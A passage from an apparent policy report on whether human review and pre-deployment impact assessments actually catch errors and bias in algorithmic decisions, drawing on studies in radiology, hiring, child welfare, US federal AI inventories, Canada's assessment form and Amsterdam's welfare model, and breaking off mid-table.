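Participants had little insight into any of this. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and users of the two AIs rated them equally fair. An institution therefore learns very little by surveying its reviewers about how they use a system. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted feedback on whether their decisions were right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025)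 likewise recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Participants in the experiment had to guess how many sums a stranger could do from the same six facts the AI had used, with no other information to check it against. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how well a hiring manager who sees only a short profile and a score would catch mistakes, but a poor one for a benefits handler who has a full file and can make phone calls.

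People may also be more likely to accept advice that fits what they already believe. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction and information that cast doubt on it. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

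The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, though other writers sometimes cite it as a finding about officials. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is a plausible guess, but they had no comparison group of officials from before the scandal.

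### Doctors with a wrong suggestion in front of them

Radiologists look at the same X-ray image as the software, so they can check its suggestions directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

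| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. Some of the fall in accuracy could come from differences between these images and the ones with right suggestions. A system that is wrong on 30% of cases is also unusually bad, and radiologists in a real clinic might learn to distrust it.

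A newer study recorded where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked less often and for less time at these cases. So at least part of the problem arises before any judgment, because reviewers can't weigh evidence against the machine's answer if they don't look at it.

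Language models produce a different mix of failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of its correct advice. In another trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when the model gave them wrong advice. All of them had received the training, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

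Hiring experiments have found much greater deference than the Commission did. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people screened job applicants with recommendations from a simulated biased model. When the bias was severe, participants went along with it about 90% of the time. Taking an implicit association test first, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice, reduced their bias by 13%. The gap between 55% and 90% in two experiments on much the same kind of decision is a good reason not to apply a figure from one setting to another.

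### Where reviewers corrected the system

The best evidence in favour of review comes from a technical fault in a tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history with public services, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

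Despite the fault, the staff often identified cases that the tool had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgment. The county went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases that the tool had underrated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

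Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Among cases with lower displayed scores, there was no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. This asymmetry matters for a benefits office because its claimants suffer mainly from false alarms. However, the study judged errors against the tool's own corrected score, so some of the families with overestimated scores may have needed a visit anyway.

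Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex. For each of 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look at the list or skip it before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The study divides the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

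| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top choices | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the list ended up with a fairer selection than the software or colleagues who didn't check it. But they chose which vacancies to check the list for, and may have picked ones where more women were likely to be contacted anyway. The portal hides names, photographs and gender, so recruiters weren't reacting to seeing too few women on a list. The ratio also doesn't show whether they contacted the right people. The first author works for Jobindex.

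Both groups had access to evidence that the system had not selected for them, one through the phone call and the county's records and the other through the full CV database. Both employers had staff who knew how to do the work without the tool. Both groups also made their own decisions, whereas a reviewer who only approves or rejects an output starts from the machine's answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasized the access to original data and the earlier training most, but they could not vary these conditions to see which mattered.

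The radiologists also had the original images and years of practice, but they still missed the AI's mistakes. The hotline staff may have done better because they had a different kind of evidence than the tool did, such as a caller's account of the previous night, while a radiologist and an AI study the same image. The fault in Allegheny was also fairly easy to work around, since anyone who opened the records could see the history that the tool had counted as zero.

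It is also unclear whether future staff would do as well. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. But staff who join after a tool arrives may never get the practice that the Allegheny screeners had.

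### How often reviewers override in practice

Outside experiments, institutions rarely know which outputs were wrong. They usually have an override rate instead, and it is usually low. Poland's job centre advisers changed the category that the algorithm had given an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In 2021 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that Catalan prison staff disagreed 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. The Spanish police officers who followed VioGén in 95% of cases could only raise the risk level it gave, not lower it. This could help a victim whose risk the system had underrated, but nobody could correct a level that was too high.

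ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged requests where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI. Whether the software used AI matters little to the question of review, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

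RisCanvi's 3.2% is less damning, since staff who caught every error of a very accurate system would also override it rarely.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to separate the ability to spot errors from a tendency to object. It deals with judgments on uncertain evidence, such as whether a blurred shape on a scan is a tumour. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to reviewers. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence. Simple measures of accuracy often mix the two up (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

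Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The override rate is then:

R = pH + (1 − p)F

An institution that knows only how often reviewers override the system (R) can't work out what share of wrong outputs they catch (H) or what share of right outputs they mistakenly override (F). Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly override 2% of the rest. They make 340 overrides, of which 150 are correct and 190 are mistaken, and 350 errors pass. Other reviewers could also make 340 overrides with a very different split between correct and mistaken ones. The last column assumes a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a right output always produces a wrong one.

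| Reviewer | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors that pass | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Overrides 340 outputs at random | 17 | 323 | 483 | 806 |
| Catches 30%, mistakenly overrides 2% | 150 | 190 | 350 | 540 |
| Never overrides a right output | 340 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The reviewers in the example increase the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 540, even though they do far better than chance. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so mistakenly overriding 2% of the right outputs does more harm than correcting 30% of the wrong ones does good. To break even, the reviewers would have to catch 38% of the errors. Breaking even gets harder as systems become more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 30 and spoil 198.

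Review can still be worthwhile if some mistakes matter more than others. If every output is a proposal to refuse sickness benefit, the reviewers correctly grant it to 150 people who are entitled to it and wrongly grant it to 190 who aren't. Many governments would accept that trade-off, but they should know they are making it.

The theory also predicts the effect of telling staff to override more often. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. For these reviewers it is −0.52 − (−2.05), or 1.53. If they become readier to object but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, d′ stays the same. To catch 60% of the errors, they would then have to override about 10% of the right outputs, correcting 300 errors but creating about 960 new ones.

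More time, better evidence or a clearer screen might raise d′ itself. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, note that people can miss a cue because the screen presents it badly or shows it too briefly. If such changes let reviewers catch 60% of the system's mistakes while still overriding only 2% of its correct decisions, wrong decisions would fall from 540 to 390.

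Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For unfairness, that depends on first agreeing on a standard, as Langer and colleagues also point out. The override rates from Poland, Catalonia and Spain come without any count of wrong outputs.

### Twelve minutes or 1.2 seconds

An institution could say that humans review every case whether reviewers spend 12 minutes or 1.2 seconds on each one. For 10,000 outputs, the slower review takes 2,000 hours and the faster one takes about three hours and twenty minutes. At €40 an hour, they cost €80,000 and about €133.

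Nobody can say how many errors a 12-minute or a 1.2-second review would catch, because researchers haven't measured how catch rates rise with the time reviewers have. If the 12-minute reviewers are the ones in the example, each error they catch takes a little over 13 hours of work, which costs about €530. In 1.2 seconds a reviewer can at best notice something odd in a list, so catching even one error in a hundred would be a good result. That would be five errors, at about €27 each. A finance department that looked only at cost per corrected error would choose the 1.2-second review, and the other 495 people would bear the loss from the errors it missed.

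The benefits office with 600 flagged claims a month could review them all in twelve minutes each with one handler instead of four, but the handler could do little more than read the main documents. Slower work seems to go with better results at Jobindex, where the balance between women and men improved at each stage from the CVs recruiters saw to the people they contacted. But the study didn't assign anyone more or less time, so this is only weak evidence that extra time helps.

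### What this does to the four views

Human review has worked in Allegheny County, in daily use and with children's safety at stake. But expertise and training aren't enough on their own, because very experienced radiologists and physicians trained in AI both followed bad advice from AI systems. The evidence favours giving reviewers information the system doesn't have over giving them more training.

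When a system is already accurate, an ordinary reviewer may add more mistakes than they remove, which favors automated monitoring. In the GPT-4 trial, professionals failed to benefit from a model that outscored them. Models are now far more accurate than GPT-4 was, which strengthens the argument. But if Allegheny had acted on the scores without human review, every faulty score would have taken effect.

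The evidence that outside pressure weakens human review comes more from the field than from experiments. No manager was counting closed cases in the Commission's study, so it offers little evidence of how institutions weaken review. Poland's job centres and Cigna's batches are better evidence of this. The Dutch civil servants' performance may be a sign that public scandal improves judgment.

Of the views considered, the results best support requiring proof that human review works before a system is used. Nobody could have predicted from a procedure manual that hotline staff would recognise a faulty score and radiologists wouldn't. Green's doubts about human reviewers seem too broad given the Allegheny results, but his demand for evidence seems better supported. EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes, and almost no institution that reports an override rate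 has shown that its oversight improves outcomes.

### A trial that would settle it

The dispute is partly about whether review works in offices with real queues, and a trial in such offices could answer that. If 30 benefits offices used the same software, a ministry could randomly assign them to three groups. In the first, handlers would see the software's flag and have 12 minutes per claim. In the second, they would have 48 minutes per claim, tax records the software hadn't used, and a screen that hid the software's reasons until they had recorded a first view. In the third, handlers would choose and decide claims without the software, which would run unseen so its outputs could be compared later.

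A separate team would then decide a random sample of the claims again, including those where nobody had overridden the system. The team would need evidence from doctors and employers, and shouldn't know which group a claim came from. Appeals can't replace this sample, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. The trial should last at least a year, since reviewers may grow less careful as they get used to a system.

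Sánchez describes a similar test already done in medicine, the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common with AI than without. Such a trial is a better test than tracking how often radiologists disagree with the software, because it measures what happened to the patients.

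In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that American anti-fraud pilots should examine how staff use AI scores as well as their accuracy. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that such tests require specialist skill, may not carry over to other settings, and might need repeating whenever the software or staff change. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a full test where the checklist leaves doubt.

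The comparison would cost about €320,000. To distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 45% at the usual levels of statistical confidence, the ministry would need about 160 wrong outputs in each group that sees them. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each of those groups would have to decide about 3,300 claims again, or more if claims from the same office tend to resemble one another. With a third group of the same size and 48 minutes per claim, the work would take about 7,900 hours. One office could never justify that expense, but thirty offices that each spend 320 extra hours a month on review would spend more than that every month without knowing whether the extra review worked.

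## What assessments made before use fail to see

A ministry would pay for a trial like that only if it already thought the software was risky. In most institutions, that judgment comes from an assessment staff write before anyone has used the system. Even careful staff who answer every question truthfully can miss the fault that later harms people.

### Calling a system low-risk

US agencies have to assess only high-impact AI, so a system that an official judges not to be high-impact needs no assessment. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, has often made that judgment. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department listed in January as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The 46 belong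 to categories, such as law enforcement and biometrics, that are normally treated as high-impact. For most of these 46 uses, the department's reason was that the AI only supports a decision.

One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information from warrants and criminal records for deportation officers. The department says that ELITE produces only tidied-up addresses and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. But if an address is wrong, officers may go to the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case.

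Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, rejects the argument that an AI system isn't high-impact because a human reviews its output. Froude writes that people can't set an output aside once they have seen it, so it becomes part of the basis for what they do next. The article's best example is a network of surveillance towers whose software picks out people in camera images and alerts border agents. The Department of Homeland Security says this isn't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to an item. But the alerts determine where armed agents go. An agent who drives out can see whether an alert was right, but nobody checks the images that produced no alert.

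Froude overstates the case in places. The article states that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, but Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement. They probably include Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that immigration agents carry and that the department does list as high-impact. People can also disregard an output they have seen, as the bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment mostly did. Reviewers vary in how much they depend on a tool, and an agency can find out how much only by testing. The department's reasoning is flawed because it justifies skipping these tests by assuming that review is independent, which is what the tests would check.

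The department published a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had mostly filled in the missing risk sections for high-impact uses and had moved several tools between categories.

| Tool | Change | What the department published about it |
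|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact | No reason; it deleted the earlier risk answers |
| Consular Consolidated Database, used to screen visa applications | No longer high-impact | It works as an advanced search function |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | From operational back to pilot | No reason; it deleted the earlier risk answers |
| Answer Engine, used in airport screening | Now high-impact | No reason, but it described its risk practices and called an appeal process "not applicable" |

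The licence-plate tool had been operational since September 2025. As a small pilot, it could be exempt from the minimum practices. The change may be genuine, since an agency that can't meet the practices should scale a tool back. But without a reason or the old answers, an outsider can't tell whether the department has restricted the tool or only relabelled it.

The inventory may also be incomplete. Nextgov reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses missing from its earlier reporting, including a face-recognition system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the department agreed with its recommendation to check the inventory's entries for accuracy.

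Since September 2026, a new AI directive has also let the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the White House memorandum should still apply. Critics quoted by Wilkinson object that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or end date.

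### Human review as a reason not to test

The federal personnel office (OPM) has given every agency advice based on the same reasoning. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), told agencies on 27 August that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, checking a file before a job offer, and screening and summarising applications. Staff at the office wrote in OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious", at a time when hiring someone took 87 days on average.

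Kupor's argument is more careful than Homeland Security's. He writes that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool from the high-impact category. A tool is exempt when an official independently reviews the evidence, because that review then provides the justification for the decision. The official must look at the applicant's whole file and use it to justify the decision, and should be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If officials in practice just approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, regardless of the formal procedure.

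This standard is sensible but conflicts with the reason for buying the tool. Suppose a job attracts 400 applicants and reading a full application takes 15 minutes, or 100 hours in total. If officials read only the AI's summaries, at two minutes each, they need about 13 hours. To keep its exemption, an agency would probably have to give up most of the 87 hours saved. There is some middle ground, because Kupor wants each summary to point to the documents behind it. An official who can go straight to the right page may need only six minutes per application, though someone would have to check that officials open the page.

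Kupor recommends sampling the results for accuracy, especially when they would remove an applicant. His model wording for a determination also commits the agency to revisit it if tests or audits show that review isn't working as documented. But an agency that has made the determination no longer has to do the testing and monitoring the memorandum requires, so it may have no findings that would lead it to revisit the decision. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the clear instructions but warned that summaries and recommendations will obviously affect who gets hired.

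In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies, signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to find fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's inspector general reported in September that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI and had left the pilot out of its inventory. Managers told the inspectors that the pilot wasn't high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

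By then the pilot had grown. SBA (2026) announced in July that it was formalising the programme and using the software to help investigate and prosecute fraud. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for finding high-impact uses, but it will now have to apply that process to a tool that investigators already rely on. The gap in the inventory also followed earlier lapses. GAO (2026) found that the agency had published its first AI inventory only that March, and that its officials couldn't establish why there were no earlier ones.

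The EU has a narrower exit. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
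- it only prepares for an assessment.

Software that scores job applicants is high-risk in Europe even if a recruiter reads every file, because systems that profile people can't be exempted. A US agency could use the same software and determine that it isn't high-impact.

Article 6(3) is weak because providers apply it to their own products. A provider must document why its system is exempt before selling it, and must register it. A regulator can later overrule the classification and fine a provider that used the exemption to evade the rules. The provider's reasons refer to the purpose it sells the system for. A benefits office could buy an exempt tool that sorts incoming letters by subject and start using it to put suspicious claims at the top of the pile. The Act then treats the office as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, but a team leader who changes a setting is unlikely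 to know that.

### Systems that nobody assessed

Counting the AI systems that lack an assessment requires a list of all the systems, and few governments have one. The Netherlands Court of Audit came close to compiling one in 2024, when it asked 70 government organisations to report every AI system they were using, were testing or had recently stopped using. They reported 433 systems, of which 287 were in use or on trial (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

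| Had the organisation weighed the risks? | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| It didn't know | 74 | 26% |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), describes more than half of the systems as having no assessment, but that figure combines "no" and "don't know" answers. Some of the 74 may have had one. Still, an organisation that doesn't know whether it assessed a system is unlikely to be acting on the assessment.

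Some organisations had defensible reasons for not assessing a system. Several said they would do so once a trial had shown how it worked, and others said theirs used no personal data. But a third of the systems that organisations themselves called high-risk had no assessment. Most of the completed assessments were data protection assessments, and some were quick scans. Staff complained that they couldn't tell when an assessment was good enough.

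The organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk and 30 as high-risk. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, said they have an incentive to choose the lowest class because it spares them the requirements. The ratings were inconsistent. Three organisations reported fingerprint-matching systems, and one rated its system minimal risk, another limited and the third high. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which the law allows for. One organisation admitted its classifications were provisional and would probably change when it did them properly.

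The organisations supplied all of these answers, and the court didn't check them. Two years earlier it had examined nine government algorithms itself, and six failed its basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022)). Nine algorithms are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to doubt that all 132 assessments would pass an inspection.

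Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the Dutch public algorithm register. The register has since grown from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 later that year. But it also holds simple rule-based software, and an entry doesn't prove that anyone weighed the risks, so the growth can't be compared with the court's figures. A similar gap exists in the US, where the tax agency has hundreds of uses of AI and hadn't assessed the risks of some of them by September 2026, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

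### What the form leaves out

An institution that completes an assessment learns only about the matters on the form. GAO reviewed AI risk assessments that US agencies wrote for whole sectors of critical infrastructure, and none measured both the severity and the likelihood of harm. The agencies had 90 days to do the work, and their guidance from the Department of Homeland Security was incomplete.

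Canada has more experience with a standard form than most countries. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a new system that makes or helps make decisions about people. They must also publish the result. Answers about the project, the data, the algorithm and the consequences of a decision produce a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Answers about safeguards produce a separate mitigation score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its raw score. The final score puts the system on one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

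The deduction can remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Suppose a Canadian benefits office gets a raw score of 55%, which is Level III, where that requirement applies. If the office promises enough safeguards, its score falls to about 47%, which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. One way to earn mitigation points is to confirm that staff will be able to override the system, so having an override could help the office avoid the duty to have a person decide.

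Besides answering questions about the model, departments must report whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the project will have major effects on staff. But they choose most answers from a menu. A department that truthfully confirms that staff can override the system and that it will log overrides gets the same points whether staff have 48 minutes per case or 90 seconds, and whatever happens to a handler who overrides too often. Those conditions decided whether review worked in Poland's job centres. Even if the form recorded them, a department could change them the week after publishing it.

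The immigration department's form for its visa software shows what an assessment made before use can miss. The software sorts applications for temporary visas and can find routine applicants eligible, while officers decide the rest. It can't refuse anyone, and the department's answers put it at Level II. That rating seems reasonable for applicants the software finds eligible. For the others, much depends on how officers treat applications that the software did not pass as routine, and on how long those applications wait. An assessor could find that out only by watching the officers work or comparing their decisions with and without the sorting.

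*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Elish and four colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, describes a general problem with assessment forms: an "impact" is something the form's designers chose to measure, and it can differ from the harm that people experience. The report calls for affected people to help decide what counts as an impact. This would probably have helped in the visa case, since applicants know how a long wait affects them.

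People who are missing from the data are harder to notice, because a department can test the data it holds for errors and find none. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a child welfare tool in Allegheny County that drew on records of public services, such as public mental health treatment. A family that paid for a private therapist left no such record. Even if every entry in the county's files was correct, the tool had much more information about poor families than about rich ones.

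Published forms are also few. By April 2024, Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had found about 300 uses of AI in Canada's federal government, but the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. The form therefore covered little of the government's AI. This doesn't show that departments broke the rule, because many of the 300 uses were outside it, either because they were experiments, didn't involve decisions about people or dated from before April 2020.

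### What only the vendor knows

A department can't fully assess a system if it lacks facts about how the system was made. This problem emerged in a court case about South Wales Police, which began using live face recognition in public places in 2017. The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, compared passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The force had written a data protection assessment and an equality assessment, but it didn't know whose faces NEC had used to train the software. NEC declined to give details because they were commercially confidential.

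In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the force had broken its equality duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was worse at recognising women or people from ethnic minorities. The judges understood why a company would keep its data secret, but held that neither this secrecy nor an officer's check of the matches discharged the force's own duty. They also found the data protection assessment deficient, partly because it hadn't dealt with how much discretion officers had over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

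The court found that the force didn't know whether the software was biased, and made no finding that it was. That is a more useful precedent for a benefits office than a finding of bias would have been, since an office that copies an accuracy figure from a supplier's brochure would be in much the same position. Homeland Security's argument about human review would probably have failed in that court too, at least as an answer to the question of bias.

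The Court of Audit counted 287 systems at Dutch organisations, which had bought 83 of them from outside suppliers. An organisation can't begin to assess AI it doesn't know it has, and one told the auditors that organisations may well acquire AI unknowingly because ordinary IT products increasingly contain it.

Shared assessments make the dependence worse. The AI Act allows deployers to rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases, so 50 benefits offices might all use the same one. If the provider tested the software on claimants in a city with few seasonal workers, all 50 offices will inherit that gap, and it will affect the rural ones most. Hospitals have found that purchased models can perform much worse on their own patients than the vendor reported.

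Before they sign, offices can protect themselves through the terms of the contract, which could require the vendor to provide error rates for each group of claimants, a description of the training data and notice of every update. It could also let the office test the software on its own old claims. A national agency can insist on such terms, but a town with one benefits office probably can't unless it buys together with others.

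### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did almost everything that critics of assessments ask for. The city wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Caseworkers already made that choice, but officials thought a model could make it more fairly, with fewer people investigated. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained the model, its test results and internal documents, and described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

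The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier welfare claims, and left out nationality and gender. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, which recorded only what the city had found among the people it chose to investigate. The city also hired consultants and asked outside experts for criticism.

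In testing, the first version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, because other facts about a person can stand in for it. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different groups in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. On paper, the city now had an explainable model and a record of both the fault and its correction. Many institutions would have stopped assessing the model then and put it into use.

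Amsterdam first ran a three-month pilot in 2023, in which the model scored about 1,600 real applications and the city compared its results with those of caseworkers. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications with something wrong. The bias had also returned in a different form, since the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

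Some of the reversed bias may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of honest applicants in each of two groups of 400, the measured rates would still differ by at least five points in about one pilot in thirteen. The city didn't need to settle this, because a model that leads to more investigations without uncovering more errors isn't worth using, even if it treats every group alike.

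People who favour assessments can fairly call this a success, because the city found a fault, tried to fix it, tested the repair and stopped before the model went into routine use. The assessment had a visible consequence, which makes this case much better evidence than a completed form and supports Green's demand for proof before use.

But a version of the model passed the written assessment and the tests on old data, then failed within three months of being used on real applicants. Only the pilot revealed this, and neither Article 27 nor Canada's form requires a live comparison with the staff who already do the work. If Amsterdam had done only what those rules require, it would probably have kept the model.

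The city also heard objections from its Participation Council, which represents people on welfare and opposed the project from an early stage. Members thought the city was treating applicants as suspects and doubted that it should predict wrongdoing at all, which no test of the model could settle. Officials listened to the council but continued the project. The council got the result it wanted because the model performed badly, so Amsterdam's example is little guide to what a city would do with a model that worked well but that the people it scored still didn't want.

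Other places may find Amsterdam's example hard to copy. The city had its own data scientists, half a million euros and a politician willing to write the money off. It also still employed the caseworkers, so it could go back to the old method in a day. That method has its own biases, and the city ended the project without fixing them.

### How to tell whether an assessment changed anything

The numbers of completed assessments and discontinued systems are both poor evidence of what assessments achieve. In the Dutch count, organisations said that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as well as expected or better. They gave up some for ordinary reasons, such as having nobody to develop them further. Homeland Security retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond, between January and July 2026. The deadline for the minimum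 practices fell in those months and may have been the cause, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Better evidence would come from comparing what an institution planned before an assessment with what it did afterwards. A ministry could require each office to file its plan first, and later list what it had changed and why. Three rejected systems and a dozen new limits on use from 40 assessments would show that the assessments were having some effect. If all 40 systems went ahead as planned, the ministry should doubt the assessments before concluding that the plans needed no changes. It would also need to publish the rejected plans, because registers mostly list systems that went ahead.

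Homeland Security's classification of its 46 exempted uses is easy to check independently. An outside panel could read the facts about each use, without seeing the department's conclusions, and classify it again. The department's judgment would look sound if the panel disagreed about four uses, but if it disagreed about thirty, human review would look more like an excuse for exempting them.

A ministry could also give the people who write assessments the kind of test that EDPS recommends for reviewers. It could send ten offices the documents for a system with a known fault, such as the first version of Amsterdam's model, and ask each for an assessment. Offices that missed the fault would learn that their assessment form can miss such faults. The documents wouldn't show a fault that appears only in live use, like the one in Amsterdam's pilot, so the test should also record how many offices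 asked for a pilot.

If Canadian departments adjust their answers to avoid stricter duties, an unusual number of systems should score just below 50%. If the duties work, systems just above 50% should make fewer harmful mistakes than similar systems just below it. Only a few dozen forms have been published, too few to test either prediction, and testing the second would also require departments to publish their systems' error rates.

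## Can the scoring and profiling of individuals be overseen case by case?

Handlers who read the files may catch faults that an assessment missed, but they usually won't notice unequal treatment of groups, because they read one file at a time and would have to compare files to see it.

### A fault that no single file contains

Suppose a national benefits agency pays 100,000 people, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. In each group, 5% have broken a rule, for instance by not reporting earnings. The agency's software flags 1,600 people in each group for investigation, and in both groups 10% of those flagged turn out to have broken a rule.

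| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80,000 | 20,000 |
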